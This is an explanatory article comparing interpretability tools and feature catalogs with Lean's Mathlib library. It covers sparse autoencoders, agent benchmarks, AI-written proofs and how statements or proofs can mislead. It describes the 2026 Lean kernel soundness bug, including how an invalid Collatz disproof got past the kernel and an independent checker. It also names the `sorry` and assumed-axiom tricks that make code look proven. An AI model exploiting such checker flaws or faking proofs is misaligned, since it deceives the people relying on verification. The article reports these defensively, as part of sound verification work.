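# Interpretability tools and feature catalogs compared with a formal mathematics library

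## What are these tools and catalogs, and why compare them with a mathematics library?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers in the field share a growing set of resources. Code libraries (TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens) let them inspect a model's internals, a public website called Neuronpedia catalogs millions of parts of models, and published diagrams called attribution graphs trace how a model produced particular outputs. These resources are the field's nearest equivalent to a library in which later work builds on earlier work.

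Mathematics has a stricter version of such a library in Mathlib, the main community-maintained library for Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Mathlib is a working example of what it takes for strangers to build on one another's results, so it is a useful standard for interpretability, a younger field.

### Inside a transformer

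Almost all of this equipment is for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept for each token. The rest of the network is a stack of blocks, and each block holds an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Every layer takes the current total as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last block, the residual stream at a given token is therefore a plain sum:

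$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( a_\ell + m_\ell \right)$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block $\ell$. A final step converts the sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores set the probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and copies forward what came next, so "Sally" becomes the likely continuation. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function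 to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. Elhage and colleagues say there are usually four neurons for each number in the residual stream.

An activation is the set of numbers that a network computes at one internal point while processing one input. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the activation of the residual stream is 2,304 numbers per token. A hook point is a named place in the network where a tool can read the activation, or change it and let the model run on. In the naming scheme of TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, `blocks.8.hook_in` is the residual stream entering block 8 (the ninth block, since the count starts from zero), and `blocks.8.mlp.hook_out` is the output of that block's MLP layer.

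### From neurons to learned dictionaries

An activation is easy to read out, but it is hard to say what its 2,304 numbers mean without some smaller unit that a person can understand. Many researchers gave up on the most obvious unit, the single neuron, because, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains, a neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in an image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

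The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features are present in any one input. Bricken and colleagues also show that training can favor mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

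Their answer was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. That set is the SAE's dictionary. An encoder computes how much of each direction is present, and a decoder adds the directions back up:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

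Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f$ is a list with one number for each direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. Training determines both matrices and both offsets ($b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$).

A toy case with three-number activations shows the arithmetic. Let the dictionary hold four directions, one more than the activation has numbers:

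$$d_1 = (1,1,1), \quad d_2 = (1,-1,-1), \quad d_3 = (-1,1,-1), \quad d_4 = (-1,-1,1)$$

Let each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ be the matching direction divided by 3, with $b_{\text{enc}} = 0$ and $b_{\text{dec}} = (1,0,0)$. Subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation $x = (3,2,2)$ gives $(2,2,2)$. The encoder's four sums are $2, -\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{2}{3}$, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so $f = (2,0,0,0)$. The decoder returns $2d_1 + b_{\text{dec}} = (3,2,2)$, which reconstructs $x$ exactly using only the direction $d_1$.

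Now mix two directions, $2d_1 + d_2$, so that $x = (4,1,1)$. The encoder gives $f = (\tfrac{5}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3}, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is about $(3, 1.33, 1.33)$. The SAE has picked out the right two directions but got the amounts wrong, because four directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of three dimensions. Errors of this sort are the price of a dictionary larger than the space it describes, and they stay small only while few directions are active together. Training therefore minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of $f$:

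$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparse answers. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

### Latents and features

A latent is a numbered unit of a trained dictionary, with its encoder row and decoder direction. A feature is the property of the input or output that people take the latent to represent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using "feature" for a concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. Usage varies a good deal, however. Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions features, while *Position* (2025) uses "feature" for the SAE's unit and "concept" for its meaning.

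The distinction matters when there are two dictionaries. Neuronpedia has a record for latent 24074 in a dictionary of 24,576 latents, trained on the residual stream entering block 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This latent makes tokens such as "liness" (as in "cleanliness") and "clean" more likely. Latent 90 in a smaller dictionary, for which Neuronpedia lists the same hook point, promotes "liness", "cleaner" and "clean". The two latents seem to represent the same feature, but that judgment is debatable because latent 90 also promotes "ashore" and "robe".

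Several researchers have argued that the field gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output both times, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

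Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about claiming that a neuron has a single meaning, and gives stronger evidence that descriptions can predict when neurons fire. It reports that a judge model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It also reports that a model can do without most of its neurons on any given token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this last result comes from a single model, and measures 23 open models of different sizes. To keep their predictions nearly intact, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty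 times as many neurons as the smallest.

If neurons turn out to be good enough units, naming units will be easier, because a neuron is part of the model and has the same layer and number for everyone who downloads that model. A latent exists only within one trained dictionary, and anyone can train another. For now, most of the field's tools use some kind of learned direction, and the public catalogs contain mostly latents.

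### The shared equipment

An SAE describes activations but doesn't explain the computation between them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda identify MLP layers as the obstacle to explaining it, because a typical feature in these layers combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linearity. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so that its latents can stand in for the layer's computation.

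Dictionaries are far too large for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models instead, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes. The language model writes a short description of a latent, called an auto-interp label, based on examples of when the latent is active, so the label is a guess at the feature.

An attribution graph shows how latents and input tokens contributed to one another and to the model's output for a single prompt. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), these graphs only partly reveal the model's internal steps.

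The tools themselves divide up the labor:

- TransformerLens puts a uniform set of hook points on many different models, and the release that Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced in April 2026 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.
- nnsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced, lets a researcher write an experiment once and run it either on a local machine or on a very large model that a shared computing service hosts.
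- SAELens trains SAEs, and fetches published ones with a single command that names the release and the dictionary.
- Neuronpedia stores a record for each latent (its address, examples, label, scores and settings), and held more than 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models by the count of Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*.
- Anthropic's open-source circuit-tracing library generates attribution graphs for open models, which users can then explore and share on Neuronpedia.

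### What makes work cumulative

A body of work is cumulative when a later worker can cite an earlier result, see what it depends on and trust it without redoing it. Suppose someone wants to build on the claim that latent 24074 represents cleanliness. They need an identifier that will still refer to the same latent in five years. They need to know the model version, dictionary and text sample the claim depends on, so that if one of these proves faulty they can find out which other claims are affected. They also need some assurance that the claim is true.

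This gives three tests for the interpretability tools: stable identifiers, recorded dependencies and checked correctness. Mathlib was built around all three. Its theorems have names, Lean can list what each proof uses, and Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step.

The alternative is to redo the work. After *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, tested it by training a new SAE on a different one-layer model, and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. This was good evidence for the method, but it could not show that any particular entry among the original 4,096 was right, because the new dictionary had its own entries.

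Mathlib is a demanding standard for an empirical subject. A theorem follows from axioms, whereas a claim about a latent depends on measurements of a trained network. Many sciences accumulate knowledge without proofs, and a catalog could be much less reliable than Mathlib and still be worth citing if readers can tell how much to trust each entry.

### When the researchers are AI systems

Human specialists can fill gaps in a record with what they have learned from colleagues, such as which dictionaries are poor and which labels to ignore. An AI agent that works from the published record lacks this knowledge. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the methods sections of papers often leave out parameters an agent would need to replicate a result reliably. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that researchers record their work in machine-readable form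 as they go. It cites as a precedent the 2016 FAIR principles, a standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

Better records would help with identifiers and dependencies, but correctness is harder to establish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that the findings of interpretability agents are open-ended, can vary substantially from run to run and often have no known right answer.

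AI agents already search feature catalogs for particular concepts, with mixed success. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the model Gemma-2-9B-IT and asked each to find the best latent for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which latents responded and submitted one latent per concept. The best agent scored 65.82 overall, against 85.56 for latents chosen by experts.

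The gap between the best agent and the experts was small when they had to distinguish texts about the concept from look-alikes (92.91 against 98.92). It was wide on steering (31.47 against 57.75), which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations and checking whether the output moves toward the concept. Agents also often misread their own measurements. If an agent publishes a misreading as a catalog entry, it passes the error on to every later agent that relies on that entry.

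The benchmark also depends on the catalog. Tan and colleagues took their expert choices from Neuronpedia's collection, some of them directly from its public presets for steering, and scored every agent's activation rank relative to those choices. A poorly chosen reference latent would make all ten agents look better than they are.

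## What makes Mathlib a library that later work can build on?

Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who uses AI and Lean to check his own papers, chose Lean over other proof assistants mainly for its library. He explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) that Mathlib already holds a large body of verified mathematics. A new proof can cite that work instead of starting from the axioms. A very small theorem is the easiest place to see how this works.

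### One theorem, from its name to the kernel

For natural numbers, $a + (b + c) = b + (a + c)$. A paper would use this fact without comment. In Lean it is a declaration, meaning a named definition or theorem:

```lean
theorem Nat.add_left_comm (a b c : Nat) :
    a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) := by
  rw [← Nat.add_assoc, Nat.add_comm a b, Nat.add_assoc]
```

The name comes first, and the prefix `Nat.` is its namespace, a kind of surname that groups facts about natural numbers. The statement follows. After `by` comes the proof, which cites two earlier theorems, associativity and commutativity, and uses them to rewrite the left side until it matches the right:

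$$a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c = (b + a) + c = b + (a + c)$$

This version comes with Lean. Mathlib has a more general version, `add_left_comm`, which also covers integers, real numbers, vectors and anything else with a suitable addition. Contributors wrote only the multiplication version, and a program generated the addition version from it, with its own name and proof. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,659 such pairs in the library.

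The `rw` line runs a program, called a tactic, which builds a proof term, a complete expression in which each step names the theorem it applies and the exact values it applies it to. Lean's kernel checks this term, not the `rw` line. It computes what each step proves and compares the result with what the surrounding step requires. Here the middle step requires $a + b = b + a$, which is what `Nat.add_comm a b` proves. If any step doesn't match, the kernel rejects the whole declaration. Tactics can therefore be long and complicated, and even have many bugs, because the kernel rejects any bad term they produce.

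*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the fundamental rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are far too many steps. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a theorem, later users can cite its statement without reading the proof.

### Names change, and versions pin them down

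Mathlib's names are not permanent. Contributors rename a theorem when the naming conventions change, or when a more general result deserves the name. Suppose they decided that `add_left_comm` should become `add_swap_left`. They would leave the old name in place with a deprecation marker:

```lean
@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-01")]
alias add_left_comm := add_swap_left
```

When contributors rename a theorem in Mathlib, they can keep the old name and mark it as deprecated. Proofs that use the old name still compile, and Lean prints a warning with the new one. After several months the maintainers can delete the old name, and any proof that still uses it stops compiling. Deprecation doesn't cover every change. A contributor may keep a theorem's name but generalize its statement or change the order of its arguments, and some later proofs will then need repairs.

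For anything that has to last longer, users pin a version. A project that depends on Mathlib records a commit, an identifier that the version-control system Git computes from the library's contents and history at one moment. A theorem's name and a commit together identify one exact statement and proof, so the reference will still work in five years if someone keeps a copy of that version.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows what can happen when the Lean version isn't recorded. The site, which an AI model writes, had published 26 Lean files with 25 sets of instructions for checking them, and only one set named a Lean release. By November 2026, two of the files no longer compiled under the current release. In three others, eight theorems now also depended on the axiom of choice, although nobody had edited the files and the theorems' meaning had not changed. This happened because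 the new release derived a routine fact about equality between natural numbers in a different way, which used that axiom.

### What depends on what

Every finished proof term names everything it uses, so a program can read the dependencies of the whole library from the terms. Li and colleagues did this for Mathlib as of February 2, 2026. They found 308,129 declarations in 7,563 modules (source files) and 8.4 million edges, each running from a declaration to one it cites, or about 27 citations per declaration.

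Lean's compiler inserted 74.2% of the edges, which leaves about seven per declaration that are visible in the source code. In the small theorem above, the author typed the names of two earlier theorems, but the plus sign alone brings in Lean's general notion of addition and the entry that supplies addition for natural numbers. In a paper, readers have to fill in these dependencies themselves.

The study also sorted the edges by where they arise and found that 43.9% come only from a proof, 8.1% only from a statement, and 48.0% from both. A contributor who finds a different proof can remove an edge that comes only from the old one without changing the theorem, but an edge from the statement is part of what the theorem means. Lean's record lets a reader separate the meaning of a claim from the support for it, which an ordinary citation in a paper does not do.

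Citation counts in Mathlib mostly reflect what Lean needs in order to run, though, so they are a poor guide to what matters in mathematics. The second most cited declaration, with 69,580 citations, is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem is not in the top 100. Some of the most cited declarations are basic mathematical definitions, such as the real numbers and topological spaces, and others are parts of Lean's own machinery.

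The dependency graph also doesn't match the way people organize the library. 50.9% of edges cross from one namespace to another, and the median module uses only 1.6% of the declarations it imports. Li and colleagues also point to links that Lean has no native way to store, such as the link between a theorem and the counterexample that explains why it needs one of its assumptions. Their figures describe a single snapshot, and they inferred how contributors work from the code, without studying the review discussions.

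### What linters and reviewers add

The kernel guarantees that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is general, easy to find or worth having. Linters, programs that scan code for known problems, help with some of this. For example, Mathlib's linters flag a definition that has no documentation, or a theorem with an assumption that its proof never uses. A theorem with an unused assumption is still logically correct, but everyone who uses it has to prove that assumption unnecessarily.

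People review every change to Mathlib in public, and a maintainer must approve it before it enters the library. Reviewers ask whether a result already exists in another form, whether it holds more generally, and whether its name follows the conventions that let others guess it.

They also have to check definitions carefully, because the kernel doesn't check whether a definition matches the intended concept. Suppose a contributor defined a prime as a natural number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, which would make 1 prime. The kernel would accept the definition and every theorem that follows from it. The mistake might go unnoticed until someone tried and failed to prove that each number has a unique factorization into primes, because $6 = 2 \times 3 = 1 \times 2 \times 3$.

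### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

This gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning became a practical problem in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, responded with the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which gives four questions to ask before believing that Lean code establishes a result.

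Buzzard begins with whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and offers this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, here in ordinary notation:

$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \text{ if } n \geq 3 \text{ then } a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be any natural numbers compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A correct version has to assume that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are not zero. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. Assuming too much is more dangerous. If someone added the assumption $n < 3$ next to $n \geq 3$, no number could satisfy both, and Lean's kernel would accept a one-line proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's equation.

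A Lean expert can read a two-line statement at a glance, but many statements are far longer. In November 2026 a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups among them. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This reasoning is sound, because a wrong definition of one of these groups would probably have made the classification false and so impossible to prove. But the evidence is indirect, and a mathematician reading Mathlib rarely has to rely on evidence of this kind.

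Some of OpenAI's files fail the test in a simpler way, because they don't state the paper's main theorem. This was true of around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a PDF could easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

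Even when a formal statement matches the written one, the formal proof does not show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce a singularity, and finds that they do not correspond. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a task that no algorithm can perform. This is a worst-case result over all possible texts, not an error rate for real papers.

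The mismatch between the written proof and the Lean proof doesn't threaten the theorem either, because any Lean proof establishes it if the Lean statement is right. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, but they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. Anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or adapt it can't rely on Lean's check, because Lean checked a different argument.

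Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the company asked him to look at it. The code was 13 million lines long, and his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

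The two remaining questions, as Artificial Wasteland quotes them, are whether the code proves the theorem "as stated" and whether it exploits "a bug in Lean's official kernel". Code does not prove the theorem if it relies on `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof, or on a declared axiom that assumes the result. The command `#print axioms` exposes both. Ordinary Mathlib theorems rest on at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

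The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger measures for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. It advises using a tool called comparator, which checks an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement, but in July 2026 even this was not enough.

### The kernel bug of 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a recent version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

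De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a kind of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build it. For instance, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because trees occur inside a list. The kernel generates an auxiliary type for the nested part of such a definition. If the container had a parameter that did not appear in its contents, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression the user supplied for it. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a proof of `False`, Lean's contradiction, from which any statement follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

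Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it on July 28. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the front end checks the argument before passing it to the kernel. An attacker needed a program that directly sends the definition to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the place that the kernel skipped, but old copies had an unrelated bug that made them wrongly accept the expression there, so the disproof passed. A fix for that bug had appeared about a week earlier. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the exploit worked even with comparator.

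Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who has long worked on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, sees a fault in the design. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel and store bulky proof terms for the sake of independent checking. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had got past a kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. (Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as he acknowledges.)

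Later events weaken Paulson's point somewhat. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean developers search the kernel with a cybersecurity AI system. It found several more bugs, and according to de Moura, nanoda caught every one. This is good evidence that a second checker adds protection, although it comes from a deliberate search, not from a false theorem that somebody was about to rely on. De Moura also argues that the Collatz exploit needed a separate bug in each of two programs, so the lesson is to keep both up to date.

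*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean has since added a kernel called con-leche. It comes with a proof of its own consistency, which shows that everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking code, but it assumes that set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, so that a compiler bug would have to affect both versions to go undetected. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

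*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people rushed to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with con-leche when the proof appeared in November 2026. Breitner also reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. With several kernels in agreement, and one of them verified, an error is now much more likely to come from a mis-stated theorem than from a false proof.

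### Checked code that is not a library

AI systems can now produce checked proofs in bulk, so we can see how much of Mathlib's value comes from checking alone. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, is about five times the size of Mathlib's 2.5 million lines, and passed the same kind of kernel check. Yet Avigad and colleagues, seven prominent Lean and Mathlib experts, expect the code to have little lasting value. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the benefit of formalizing it had to come from definitions and intermediate results that others could use. Buzzard, one of the seven, praised the achievement and continued his own formalization of a more modern proof.

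The seven experts give a similar example from sphere packing. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team tried to clean up the generated code, found this harder than starting over, and discarded it. They then wrote their own version, still with plenty of AI help. The experts object to code that its producers never meant anyone to reuse, not to AI authorship itself. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function because other mathematicians later built on both.

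That same February, Buzzard (2026) had put the opposite case to the Lean community in a thread called *sloplib*. He asked what would go wrong if someone copied Mathlib and let AI fill the copy with ugly but correct proofs. He was playing devil's advocate, but he had a serious motive. AI was solving problems in areas where Mathlib had the necessary definitions, but it could not attempt the Langlands program, a major area of modern number theory, because nobody could yet state the problems in Lean. A messy library built quickly might include the needed definitions years sooner. Buzzard granted that Mathlib's standard of review was extremely high, but was unsure how much this had contributed to its success. Chris Birkbeck suggested using such a copy as a testing ground and moving the useful parts into Mathlib.

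In reply, Joseph Myers suspected that AI code would be ten times too long at several levels at once, with proofs ten times longer, ten times as many lemmas, and whole structures duplicated in slightly different forms. If so, work that is $n$ levels deep would be $10^n$ times too long, or a thousand times at three levels. Others feared that people would lose the motivation to contribute to Mathlib, since anyone who wrote a careful version of a result would hear that an AI had already done it.

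Some participants also doubted that AI could do the work at all. Shreyas Srinivas described an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-5.2 formalize a well-known theorem about distributed computing. The model kept adding overly strong assumptions to the supporting lemmas and never finished. Buzzard asked how anyone could know that a better AI wouldn't solve the problem. Later events supported him, as AI systems formalized both Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups within the year.

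Buzzard's critics have been more accurate about definitions. Buzzard thought that people could check the important ones quickly. Chris Henson expected this to take a lot of work, since he already spent significant effort on any definition that AI had helped with. Axiom's classification theorem supports Henson's view, because it rests on 5,600 lines in which no human reader is known to have checked the sporadic groups.

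In late 2025, two Mathlib maintainers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, considered a separate repository for such code, called "merely-true", but never launched it. Tau Ceti now plays a similar role. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) lists it alongside Mathlib in a survey of current projects, and notes that Mathlib grows steadily under human curation. By October 2026, Tau Ceti had more than 3 million lines, already more than Mathlib, and was growing fast. It also shows that AI-written code can be built on, because the statement of the classification theorem uses its definitions, although the builder was itself an AI system, which can search hundreds of files without tiring. AI systems may be able to use a library that people find unpleasant, but someone still has to be able to tell what its theorems mean.

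For some mathematicians, making results usable by machines would miss the purpose of the subject. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to an argument they first made in 1979 with Alan Perlis: a theorem becomes accepted knowledge when people read, criticize and generalize it and absorb it into their work. Attention is scarce, so in their view large numbers of unread proofs make good results harder to find, and they call OpenAI's release industrial pollution. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that answers and understanding are harder to separate than outsiders suppose, because people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions to ask. Hales gives more weight to reliability, and values mathematics above all for its consistency and its support of science.

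Taylor's use of Lean is hard to reconcile with DeMillo and Lipton's account. He has it check papers that he wrote and understands, which saves human attention by catching errors before a referee has to. DeMillo and Lipton's objection is strongest against proofs that no person has read. Avigad and colleagues largely agree with them about such proofs, and warn that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none, because it could discourage people from doing the job well and a large failure would be hard to recover from.

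## How do the shared code libraries reach inside a model?

Everyone who uses Mathlib relies on the same small kernel, while interpretability researchers rely on several code libraries that read and change a model's activations as it runs. Every finding depends on those activation values being correct.

A common experiment called activation patching shows how the libraries work. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and looks at how the output changes. Take GPT-2 and these prompts:

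- "The Colosseum is in the city of" (the source)
- "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" (the target)

The researcher copies the residual stream leaving block 8 at the last token of the source prompt and puts it in the same place in the target run. The later blocks then compute from the copied activation, but they can still use the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", which haven't changed.

The usual measure is the difference between the two answers' scores, called logits. Suppose the model normally gives " Paris" a logit of 12 and " Rome" a logit of 8 on the target prompt, a difference of 4. If patching changes them to 9 and 11, the difference becomes −2, so the copied activation carried information about which city to name.

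Most open models run on PyTorch, which lets users attach hooks, functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen part of the network. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie". This intervention takes six lines of code with plain PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight. Either way, the researcher has to know what the model's programmers called each part, and the names differ from model to model.

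### The experiment in two libraries

In the current version of TransformerLens, the patching experiment looks like this:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")

_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in the city of")
source = cache["blocks.8.hook_out"][:, -1]

def patch(activation, hook):
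    activation[:, -1] = source
    return activation

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_out", patch)])
```

`run_with_cache` runs the source prompt and keeps the activation at every hook point. The next line selects the activation leaving block 8 at the last token (`-1`). `run_with_hooks` then runs the target prompt until it reaches the same hook point, passes the activation there to `patch`, and continues with the value `patch` returns.

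The nnsight version has no separate function:

```python
import nnsight
model = nnsight.TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    source = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1] = source
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
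```

According to nnsight's developer guide, the library takes the indented block of code out of the program and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code reads the output of block 8, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The model then pauses while the code makes its change. The code therefore has to access activations in the order the model computes them.

The two scripts also use different names for the same activation. `blocks.8.hook_out` is TransformerLens' name and works for every model the library supports, while `transformer.h[8].output` comes from the original GPT-2 code. In a Llama model, the second name would be `model.layers[8].output`.

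### Rebuilding the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens originally got its uniform names by rebuilding every model. Most researchers download open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and maintains `transformers`, the standard code for running them. TransformerLens 1 and 2 took only a model's weights from Hugging Face and loaded them into a single general transformer that the library's developers had written, so a script written for GPT-2 would also work on Llama.

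The drawback was that someone had to fit each new kind of model into the general transformer by hand, and any small difference from the original could be a bug. Bryce Meyer took over as the main maintainer in 2024 and asked users about their problems. Meyer reports in *TransformerLens 2.0* that people didn't know how to add a model and that it was hard to ensure that the logits matched Hugging Face's.

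A comment under the post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* shows how such a difference can arise. It gives code for loading a modified GPT-2 into TransformerLens. The code has to reset a constant in the model's normalization steps by hand, because TransformerLens overwrites the model's original value.

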